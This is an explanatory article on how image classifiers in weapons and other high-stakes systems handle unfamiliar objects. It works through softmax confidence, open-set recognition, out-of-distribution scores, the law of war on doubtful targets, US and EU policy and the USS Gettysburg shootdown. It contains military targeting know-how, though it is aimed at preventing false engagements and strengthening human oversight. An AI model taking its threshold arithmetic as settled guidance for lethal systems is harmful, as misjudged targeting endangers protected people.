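# Confidence Thresholds and Reject Options in AI Systems That Can Trigger Engagement

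## How a classifier handles an object it was never trained on

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a camera image, to one category on a fixed list. Banks use classifiers to read cheques, hospitals use them to sort scans, and armed forces use them to recognise vehicles in camera, radar and infrared data. In most uses, a wrong category wastes time or money and someone can correct it. In a few, the category triggers a physical action that nobody can undo, such as a surgical robot beginning a cut or a military engagement, meaning the use of force against an object or a person.

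Engineers can limit the damage from misclassification with a threshold and a reject option, which work together. The system scores how well an input fits the categories it was trained on, and if the score falls below the threshold, it does not accept its own classification. The reject option lets it return "unknown" or refer the case to a person. A standard neural-network classifier has neither, and its arithmetic always produces a label, whatever the input.

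### From an ambulance to the label "truck"

In a hypothetical case, a camera films a road and sends the images to a classifier. Its developers trained it only on thousands of images of tanks, trucks and artillery pieces, which are its known classes. An ambulance then drives into the camera's view.

The camera records the scene as a grid of pixel values, and detection software cuts out the patch that holds the vehicle. A neural network converts the patch, layer by layer, into a shorter list of numbers, called features, which respond to things like wheels, a boxy body or a long barrel. The last layer combines the features into one raw output, called a logit, for each known class. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and a higher one means a better match with its class. The ambulance has wheels and a boxy body but no barrel, so suppose its logits are 2.0 for truck, 1.0 for tank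 and 0.1 for artillery.

A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all three:

probability of class i = e^(logit i) / (e^(logit 1) + e^(logit 2) + e^(logit 3))

| Known class | Logit | e^logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.66 |
| Tank | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.24 |
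| Artillery | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.10 |
| Sum | | 11.212 | 1.00 |

The software picks the most probable label, "truck", and passes it on with a confidence of 0.66. This output may go to an operator's screen, a list of proposed targets or a weapon's fire control.

The table has no row for "none of these", and softmax probabilities must sum to one, so the classifier assigns all the probability for the ambulance to trucks, tanks and artillery. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe softmax confidence as a relative score that shows which known class explains the input best, but not whether any of them explains it well enough. Subtracting 5 from every logit gives −3.0, −4.0 and −4.9 but leaves the probabilities at 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. An object that matched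 all the known classes far worse would therefore get the same confidence if every logit fell by the same amount. With three classes, the top probability can never fall below one third, whatever the object is.

A threshold of 0.70 would have rejected this ambulance's truck score of 0.66. But if the boxy body had raised the truck logit to 6.0 and left the others unchanged, softmax would have returned 0.99 for truck, and the ambulance would have passed almost any threshold low enough to accept real trucks.

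### Why the confidence can be high

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) tested whether image networks with 1,000 known classes give low probabilities to unfamiliar objects. A threshold on the softmax probability helped somewhat, but the networks were very uncertain about only a small fraction of inputs from unknown classes. In one illustration, a photograph of a known class scored 0.57, while an artificial image built to trigger that class scored 0.98, though it looked nothing like it. Any threshold on that score that accepts the photograph also accepts the artificial image.

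The problem is worse for a near unknown, an object such as the ambulance that belongs to none of the known classes but closely resembles one. According to *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), this is because the object's features overlap with those of the class it resembles, and training on the known classes alone does nothing to keep the classifier's confidence down.

A more capable network does not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues took photographs of aircraft, used 50 variants as known classes and held back another 50 as unknowns. They looked only at the unknown aircraft to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9. A softmax threshold accepted 48 per cent of these as known when an older network supplied the features, and 87 per cent when a newer, stronger network did, even though the share of known aircraft that the system named correctly and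 accepted rose from 10 to about 50 per cent. These figures exclude every unknown that scored below 0.9, so they describe the dangerous cases but do not measure how common those cases are. The acceptance rate among all unknowns can be much lower. On photographs of birds, a softmax threshold with the stronger network accepted 16 per cent of all unknowns and 44 per cent of the high-confidence ones.

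Objects that resemble nothing in the training data can also score highly, for a different reason. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of such units is a patchwork of straight-line functions. An input moved far enough from the training data in almost any direction enters a final patch that extends without end, where the gap between the largest logit and the next keeps growing. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the softmax probability of some class then approaches 1. The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded, but the paper's experiments did produce high-confidence predictions on noise images. The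 paper also shows that another type of network, the radial basis function network, returns nearly equal probabilities for all classes far from its training data. High confidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the network's design, and a reviewer can fairly ask a developer which design a system uses.

### Three kinds of doubt

When a classifier does return a low probability, the reason matters as much as the number. If a vehicle is half hidden behind a wall, for example, the classifier may be unable to tell which of two known classes it belongs to, tank or truck. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls declining such a case ambiguity rejection, and points out that more training data may not help because the input may lack the information needed to decide. A second sensor, or a view from the other side of the wall, might supply it.

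Further views of the ambulance cannot settle whether it is a tank or a truck, since it is neither, and a better view may only make it look more like a truck. The useful answer is "unknown". Hendrickx and colleagues call this novelty rejection, which covers any input too dissimilar to the training examples.

A truck under a foot of snow is a different case from the ambulance if the system's developers collected all their images in summer. The truck belongs to a known class and the right label is still "truck", but the conditions are new. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the appearance of known things, such as a dog in a raincoat, from semantic shift, the arrival of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats.

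The snow-covered truck and the ambulance can both count as novelty under the definition that Hendrickx and colleagues use, since both differ from the training data. The two cases are still worth distinguishing in a system that can trigger an engagement. Developers can fix the snow problem by collecting winter images, and until they do, the system will reject real trucks. Winter images will not help with the ambulance, which the laws of war protect and the system must always reject.

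The half-hidden vehicle, the ambulance and the truck in snow could all produce the same softmax output of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. An operator who sees only "truck, 0.66" cannot know whether to wait for a better angle or suspect that the classifier has no class for the object. An investigator who later finds only that line in a log cannot tell which situation produced it.

### The reject option and open space

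The reject option is older than modern neural networks and was first developed for doubt between known classes. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, asked how a machine should read characters damaged by poor printing or noise in the device. One of his criteria was to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the two rates. The rule that survives from this work, as stated in *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025), is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. This rule is optimal if the probabilities are right, which is reasonable to hope for with a smudged letter because it is still some letter of the alphabet. The assumption fails for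 the ambulance because the classifier assigns no probability to its true class.

Chow's reader did closed-set classification, in which every object the system will meet belongs to a class in its training data. Open-set recognition drops that assumption, so the system must classify objects from the known classes and reject all others. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of the problem, according to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021).

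Their illustration is a classifier for dogs, with frogs and birds as the other training animals. The training procedure draws a boundary between the dogs and the rest, and everything on the dogs' side of it counts as dog, without limit. A raccoon lands on that side, a long way from any dog in the training data, and receives the label "dog" because nothing stands between it and the boundary. Scheirer and colleagues use the name open space for the region far from all known data, where a developer has no good basis for assigning any label. The risk of labelling it anyway is, in their simplest version, a fraction:

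open space risk = (open space labelled as the class) / (all space labelled as the class)

A classifier whose "truck" region fit tightly around the training trucks would have an open space risk close to zero, and one whose region extended without limit would have a risk close to one. However, shrinking the region excludes real trucks that look a little unusual. The recognition function is therefore defined as the one that minimises the open space risk plus a weighted measure of the errors on the training data.

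The same paper offers a rough measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

If the three classes of the invented system are both the training classes and the targets, openness is 1 − √(6/15), or about 37 per cent, when 12 kinds of object use the road, and about 86 per cent when 300 do. Scheirer and colleagues expected openness to approach 100 per cent for almost any unconstrained real-world problem. The formula counts classes but does not account for how similar they look, so adding an ambulance class raises openness as much as adding a bicycle class, although the classifier is much more likely to mislabel an ambulance as a truck.

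Developers can give the classifier a fourth class, "other", and train it on images of ambulances, buses and tractors. This helps with the objects they thought of. Bendale and Boult accept an "other" class for that purpose but object that nobody can train on every possible unknown. The developers may leave out fire engines or harvesters, and they cannot include vehicles that did not exist when they collected their images. Bendale and Boult also note that the 2013 definition does not specify how to measure distance from the training data, or in what space. Much of the later work on scores is an attempt to fill that gap.

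Military software was slow to adopt the idea. Automatic target recognition algorithms pick out targets in sensor data. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) wrote that existing algorithms assumed that the classes in use would be the same as those in training, and were not robust to unknown classes.

### What the label sets in motion

How much harm a wrong label does depends on the system that uses it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, though a person may supervise it and may be able to stop it. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, or filters the information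 about them, for a person who decides. Autonomous weapons work in the attack phase of an operation. Decision-support systems are also used earlier, for example to draw up lists of targets, and afterwards, to assess the damage.

In an autonomous weapon, the threshold determines whether a label can lead directly to the use of force. If the ambulance is labelled "truck" with a score of 0.99, the threshold is 0.70 and trucks are permitted targets, the weapon attacks unless another safeguard stops it. An attack on something that is not a valid target is called a false engagement. One can also occur when the label is correct, as when the weapon attacks a farmer's truck, because the classifier's score can't be used to determine who owns the truck, whatever the threshold.

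In a decision-support system, the threshold determines what the operator sees and in what form. If the ambulance scores above the threshold, it appears on the screen as a proposed target labeled "truck". If it scores below, the designers may have the system show it with a question mark or not show it at all. Hiding low-scoring objects can cause a missed target, which is a valid target that the system rejects or classifies as something else. If the software silently drops a real tank that scored 0.65, the operator has no sign that there was anything to look for.

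Blanchard and Bruun describe the harm from a false identification as direct when an autonomous weapon makes the error and indirect when a decision-support system does, because a person must first believe the support system's output and act on it. That person is a safeguard only if they sometimes disagree with the system. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or lack of output despite available evidence against it, can reduce the person's decision to a formality.

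Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence missile system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. In any system with two such modes, if engineers chose a threshold on the assumption that an operator would catch the errors, switching to the automatic mode removes that safeguard but leaves the threshold unchanged.

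## What the system must do when the result is "unknown"

Before looking at any score or threshold, a reviewer should find out what the weapon or the operator's screen does when the classifier returns "unknown", because an "unknown" result achieves nothing if the weapon attacks anyway. The developer should be able to produce a written rule for this case and name the person who approved it.

There are four main responses, which designers can use alone or in sequence.

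| Response | Main cost | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and keep watching | A real target may escape or attack first | Enough time and fuel to wait |
| Gather more data | Delay, and sometimes danger to the sensor or its crew | A new view that would add information |
| Ask an operator | Delay, and the attention of someone with other work to do | A working data link and an operator who can learn something the classifier cannot |
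| End the mission | The lost opportunity, and sometimes the weapon itself | A safe way to stop, such as returning or landing |

A developer can assign numbers to these costs and derive a threshold from them only after someone has chosen how the system responds to an "unknown" result, because the cost of a rejection depends on what follows it.

Gathering more data suits the half-hidden vehicle but is riskier with the ambulance. Suppose each new image of the ambulance has a 5 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold as a truck, and the system keeps looking until one does. If the images were independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 20 images would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Successive video frames resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but repeated attempts still effectively lower the threshold. Limiting the number of attempts helps, as does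 requiring most of the images to agree.

A system that asks an operator what to do also needs a response for when no answer comes, because the link may fail or the operator may be busy with another alarm. If that response is to fire, getting no answer has the same effect as getting authorisation. A reviewer should also ask what the operator will see, since a person can read "unknown" as reassurance or as a warning.

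Ending the mission is the easiest response to defend, but also the hardest to persuade military users to accept. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) considers weapons that disengage as soon as they detect a risk to civilians. He writes that this is less technically demanding but severely limits the weapon's usefulness. Some weapons already abandon attacks automatically. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area searching for enemy radars, breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact, according to its manufacturer.

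The SPICE-250, another Israeli munition, uses image recognition to find a target assigned by an operator. Sari reports that, according to the manufacturer, the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the weapon may attack something else when it cannot find that target. A reviewer who examined only the recognition software would miss this setting.

### A defender under missile attack

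Holding fire is usually the safest response for people near the target. For the crew of a ship under missile attack, it may be the most dangerous one. The time available for a decision is roughly:

decision time = (detection range − minimum intercept range) / missile speed − minimum intercept range / interceptor speed

Suppose a missile approaches a ship at 300 metres per second, the ship's interceptor flies at 600, and the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away. The crew has about 58 seconds to launch if the radar detects the missile at 25 kilometres, but only 15 if it detects it at 12. An operator who needs 20 seconds to assess an unknown object can answer in time only in the first case. In the second, asking the operator has the same effect as holding fire.

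Firing on everything the ship cannot identify could kill the crews of friendly aircraft and airliners. Designers can instead use the available seconds for actions that the ship's crew can reverse or that destroy nothing, such as jamming, launching decoys or preparing an interceptor without firing it. They can also permit fire on an unidentified object only if its speed, height and course fit a missile and no friendly aircraft should be flying that way. This rule is only as reliable as the ship's information about friendly aircraft. Commanders who still decide to fire on unknowns at short range accept some false engagements in exchange for fewer missile hits. They should make that decision before the attack, using estimates of both.

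### The legal rules on doubt

Three provisions of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war and the protection of its victims, bear on a result of "unknown". Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker in doubt must presume that a house, school, place of worship or other object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not making an effective contribution to military action. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives and have no special protection, such as that of an ambulance.

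The presumption in Article 52(3) covers only objects that normally serve civilian purposes, so an attacker who cannot tell whether a vehicle is a bus or an armoured carrier does not know whether the presumption applies. Article 50(1) still protects the people inside if their status is in doubt. Article 57 matters most for a reject option because its duty to verify applies whatever the object turns out to be.

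Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides the duty to verify into four steps. The attacker gathers information, assesses how reliable it is, decides whether the law treats the object as a military objective, and confirms that the object about to be hit is the one assessed in the earlier steps. He calls this last step individuation. Because the duty attaches to a particular object, someone or something must establish that the object in front of the sensor is a mobile rocket launcher and not a lorry, as well as knowing that such launchers are lawful targets.

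With a weapon like the Harpy, the operator takes the legal step before launch by defining which radars count as hostile and how certain a match must be. The weapon then gathers information, compares each signal with its library and picks out a particular radar. On this account, the threshold is part of how the attacker verifies the target, and "unknown" means that the attacker has not verified this object. Attacking it would require confirmation from another source.

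However, the duty is only to make an effort, with no guarantee of the result, and "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Sari notes that an attacker may take into account the danger of gathering more information and other demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft. The law does not require a crew with 15 seconds to check what a headquarters can check in a week, but the crew must still use the means of identification it has.

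A high score does not complete verification either. The Harpy recognises its targets by their radar emissions, the feature that puts them in the hostile category. An image classifier, by contrast, relies on learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so the reliability of the result depends on how well the two correspond. A score for "truck" is based on wheels and a boxy body, but the legally relevant feature is the truck's contribution to military action.

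Lawyers disagree about when the attacker must finish verifying a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, holds that people cannot delegate legal determinations to machines. Because an autonomous weapon selects its targets after activation, the ICRC wants the user to assess, at activation, every strike the weapon could make throughout the area and period of use. Sari answers that nobody can finish verifying at that point, because the weapon has not yet found the object that must be verified.

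Under the ICRC's approach, a reviewer should ask for an area and duration small enough that the user can vouch in advance for everything the weapon might hit. If Sari is right, what the weapon does after launch is part of complying with the law, and the reviewer should ask for evidence that the reject option works. I would want both the limits and the evidence from a developer, since a narrow area limits the harm when the reject option fails.

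The United States has signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so its own manual matters more to an American reviewer. Until July 2023, the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, and it let commanders act on the available information in doubtful cases. Under the revised manual, attackers must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. For a machine, this makes "do not attack" the default, and an "unknown" result does not change it. The revision does not state how much information is enough to overcome the presumption.

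### Whether doubt can be a number

A threshold of 0.70 looks like a legal standard of certainty, but states disagree on what that standard is. Sari collects their positions. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol requires attackers to seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Many lawyers reject this as unrealistic because wartime intelligence is rarely complete. Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief and rules out attacks based on "mere speculation".

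Of these, only Norway's formula converts easily into a number (anything above 0.5). The ambulance's softmax score of 0.66 would pass that test if someone mistook it for the probability that the vehicle is a lawful target. But a softmax score is only relative to the classifier's other classes, and it doesn't reflect what the vehicle is doing or what else the commander knows.

Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage at stake and the harm a misidentification would cause. The ICRC objects more broadly that the status of people and objects depends on context and values, which nobody can reduce to a formula.

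These are good reasons not to write 0.70 into a treaty, but a weapon that accepts or rejects matches by their score still needs a cut-off. If commanders and lawyers decline to discuss it, an engineer will choose it for them. The threshold should be a minimum that a match must reach before anyone considers an attack, and it should be set separately for each type of target and area. A value suited to an empty stretch of sea may be far too low for a road that ambulances use. Sari also warns about systems that adjust their own target profiles or certainty thresholds, because they blur the line between applying a person's legal decision and making a new one.

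### Directive 3000.09 and its pending revision

The US Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The directive aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commanders and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek further operator input.

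This is the closest the directive comes to a rule on "unknown". It endorses two of the four responses, asking and stopping, but it sets no threshold and does not mention classifiers that decline to name a class. A reviewer can reasonably argue that an object the system cannot identify lies outside what the operator intended, so the requirement to stop or ask applies. The directive also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand and that show the system's status.

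The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 requiring an updated version. The article notes that the current version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The memorandum also orders annual reviews of guidance on AI, according to a White House statement quoted in Gokmen's *Trump signs 'historic directive' on AI in National Security Enterprise* (2026). Sari was still citing the 2023 text in August 2026. Anyone preparing a review should check whether the directive has been replaced before relying on the wording above.

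American targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report from Bloomberg News, describes an unpublished revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revision envisages AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them now, and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice follows the doctrine, a design that sends every "unknown" to an operator will rely on people who monitor many actions instead of initiating each one.

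### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the existing law of war applies to them. States have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

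The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A binding protocol remains possible. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed opening formal treaty negotiations, but the proposal failed.

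Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Critics quoted in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) saw it as another postponement while the technology advances. Both the praise and the criticism are fair, since the experts have gained a mandate to develop an instrument, but states have not promised that it will be binding.

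Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument without settling its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Their working draft of June 2026, which Sari analyses, requires an appropriate level of human judgement and control, depending on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. It also calls for humans to assess legal obligations. Sari criticises it for not indicating which parts of target selection or verification a machine may perform. The draft therefore gives developers no international rule on what a weapon must do with an object it cannot identify.

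### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more specific about human oversight, but it doesn't cover weapons. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices and some uses of AI in policing and infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them safely. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when people use a system's recommendations to make decisions.

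Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. A warning in a manual might make a surgeon aware of the bias without making the surgeon more likely to stop a robot that is about to cut in the wrong place. A reviewer of a civil system should ask for evidence that overseers do intervene.

The Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells an image classifier for both weapons and a high-risk civil use must still meet the Act's requirements for the civil use.

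The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The later date would apply to a surgical robot.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthi movement in Yemen had launched drones and anti-ship missiles at the carrier's group that night, and the cruiser was responsible for the group's air defence. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts the Navy's investigation, which was released a year later.

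The cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two aviators saw the interceptor turn towards them and ejected before it struck, and rescuers recovered both. The crew of the second jet, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another interceptor heading towards them. The pilot accelerated, and the interceptor passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

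Several pieces of equipment were working badly. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer, had failed intermittently in several ways, such as showing out-of-date information. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF fault involved software in Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, and that other ships had it too.

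The crew did not know how much of this information was missing. According to TWZ, the sailors on watch were unaware that the IFF system, which would have identified the jets correctly, was not working, because nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. An aircraft that does not appear as friendly looks suspicious to someone who believes that IFF is working, even though the display means almost nothing when the system has failed. Key crew members also failed to follow the steps that would have prevented the launch, and colleagues ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a lack of "forceful backup", a naval term for crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake.

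The command failures began well before that night. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had returned to the Red Sea three days earlier. Its crew took no part in planning the American strike on Yemen that preceded the Houthi attack. That night, the cruiser and the carrier gave the pilots conflicting information. The investigators held the cruiser's captain responsible and found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had little understanding of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Action at several levels, they concluded, could have prevented the shootdown.

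Neither the Navy's summary nor TWZ's account attributes the misidentification to machine learning, and a better classifier threshold would not have fixed the IFF system or given the crew more time with the carrier group. The case matters to a reviewer because faulty identification equipment can mislead people and software in the same way. IFF problems also contributed to American Patriot batteries shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003. If a weapon's software treats the lack of a friendly reply as evidence of a threat, it must check that the query was sent and that the receiver was working. If it cannot confirm both, it should show the operator that the identification equipment has failed and keep the aircraft classified as unknown.

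The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and has introduced 15 training initiatives.

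## Choosing a score that shows an input is unfamiliar

A reject option works only if the system computes a score that changes when the system meets an unfamiliar object. Softmax confidence is the usual choice, even though an unfamiliar object such as an ambulance can score 0.99. Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives, which use the logits differently, measure how far an object lies from the training examples, or change the training itself. Each score misses different objects, so a reviewer should find out which one a system uses before asking how well it performs.

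### Scores computed from the logits

Three scores need only the logits, so a developer can add any of them to a finished classifier without retraining it:

maximum softmax probability = the largest softmax probability

maximum logit = the largest logit

energy score = ln(e^(logit 1) + e^(logit 2) + e^(logit 3))

In these forms, a higher value means a more familiar object. Some software reverses the sign of the energy score, so a reviewer should check which sign a system uses.

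Adding 10 to each of the ambulance's original logits leaves softmax unchanged, as subtracting 5 did, but it moves the other two scores:

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.66 | 2.0 | 2.42 |
| 12.0, 11.0, 10.1 | 0.66 | 12.0 | 12.42 |

The natural logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, so the softmax probability does not depend on the overall level of the logits, as the other two scores do. The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most the natural logarithm of the number of classes (1.1 for three classes), so those two scores usually agree.

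The overall level of the logits matters because unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker features, which lead to smaller logits. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, recommend the maximum logit for this reason. They measured how often a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one, which would be 50 per cent by guessing. On small photographs from 20 known and 180 unknown classes, longer training and similar improvements raised the softmax result from a previously published 57.7 per cent to 82.7. Switching to the maximum logit added only 0.3 points there, but 3.5 points on a different set of photographs.

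With near unknowns, the logits can do worse than softmax. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds so that every score rejected the same share of known images, then looked at the unknowns with a softmax confidence of at least 0.9. On aircraft, the maximum logit accepted 47 per cent of these unknowns and softmax accepted 33 per cent. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals, the maximum logit accepted 45 per cent and softmax 85 per cent. The energy score stayed within a percentage point of the maximum logit in both tests. Selecting unknowns by their high softmax confidence puts softmax at a disadvantage, which makes its better result on aircraft more notable.

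An ambulance whose boxy body raises its truck logit to 6.0 would look familiar on all three scores, at 0.99, 6.0 and 6.01. If real trucks produce similar logits, no threshold on any of these scores can reject the ambulance without rejecting those trucks too.

### Distance from the training data

A developer can bypass the logits and measure where an object's features lie in relation to those of the training examples. The simplest summary of a class is its mean, the average of its training features. The Mahalanobis distance from that mean takes account of how much the class normally varies:

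distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the new object's list of features, μ is the class mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose that among trucks, a length feature has a standard deviation of 4, a height feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. A vehicle 4 units longer than the average truck is at a distance of 1, which is ordinary, while one 4 units taller is at a distance of 4.

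Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, use this distance to identify drones by their radio signals. They trained a network on 18 types of drone and withheld six. For each known type, they computed the mean and covariance of the features, measured how far that type's signals lay from the mean, and set a separate threshold by the three-sigma rule:

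threshold for a class = average distance within the class + 3 × standard deviation of those distances

The system assigns a new signal to the nearest class unless the distance reaches that class's threshold, in which case it returns "unknown".

For the road camera, the rule would set a higher threshold for a more varied class. If the training trucks lie 2.0 from their mean on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 3.5, and the system classifies an ambulance at 3.2 as a truck. If the trucks were more uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold would be 2.6 and the system would reject the same ambulance. Adding unusual trucks to the training data can therefore make the system more likely to accept an ambulance as a truck.

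Liu and colleagues describe three sigma as a 99.7 per cent confidence boundary, which assumes that the distances follow a normal distribution. Without that assumption, up to 10 per cent of the distances could lie above the boundary (1 divided by 1 + 3²). Both figures apply only to known drones, so they don't measure how many unknown drones fall inside the boundary. Liu and colleagues report that the system successfully rejected the withheld drones, but they used only one division into known and unknown types, and they acknowledge that the normal approximation needs more study in complex radio environments.

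A mean also describes some classes badly. One of the withheld drones gave off different signals when hovering, recording and navigating, and the software that grouped the rejected signals split that drone's signals into two groups. A known class like this would have a mean between its groups, and its threshold would have to cover the empty space between them.

Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this problem by keeping the features of every training example and measuring the distance from the new object to the k-th closest:

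nearest-neighbour distance = distance from z to its k-th closest training example

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but the system has to store and search all the examples, and with a small k a few mislabelled images can make unfamiliar inputs near them look familiar. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour score at its default threshold rejected under 5 per cent of known aircraft but accepted about 90 per cent of unknown ones. A simplified Mahalanobis score, also at its default, rejected 65 per cent of known aircraft and accepted 14 per cent of unknown ones. Neither default would suit a system that has to find real targets and leave everything else alone, but the two thresholds were not equally strict, so the figures do not show which score is better.

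Any distance fails if the network gives known and unknown objects the same features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network was 95 per cent accurate on its own three classes, but the Mahalanobis distance scored only 54 per cent at telling dogs from those classes, on the measure where guessing scores 50 per cent. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats' because the network could tell cats from trucks and aeroplanes without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

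Irrelevant differences can also obscure useful ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best revealed a particular set of unknowns, the Mahalanobis result improved by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one set of unknowns made detection worse on others, and a developer cannot choose them without examples of the unknowns.

### OpenMax, step by step

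OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult proposed as a replacement for softmax, combines distances with logits. It also adds a "none of these" output, which softmax lacks.

The developer starts with a trained classifier and the training images it classifies correctly. Each image's list of logits is its activation vector, and the average vector for each class represents that class's typical pattern. For example, a photograph of a great white shark produces high logits for other sharks and for whales, but low ones for baseballs.

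The next step is to measure how far each image's activation vector lies from its class mean and to fit a curve, the Weibull distribution, to the largest distances. Statisticians use this distribution for extreme values, and the fit ignores typical images because the unusual ones show where the class ends. For a distance d greater than a starting point t, the curve gives

outlier probability = 1 − e^(−((d − t) / s)^k)

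where s sets the scale and k the shape. Each class has its own values of t, s and k.

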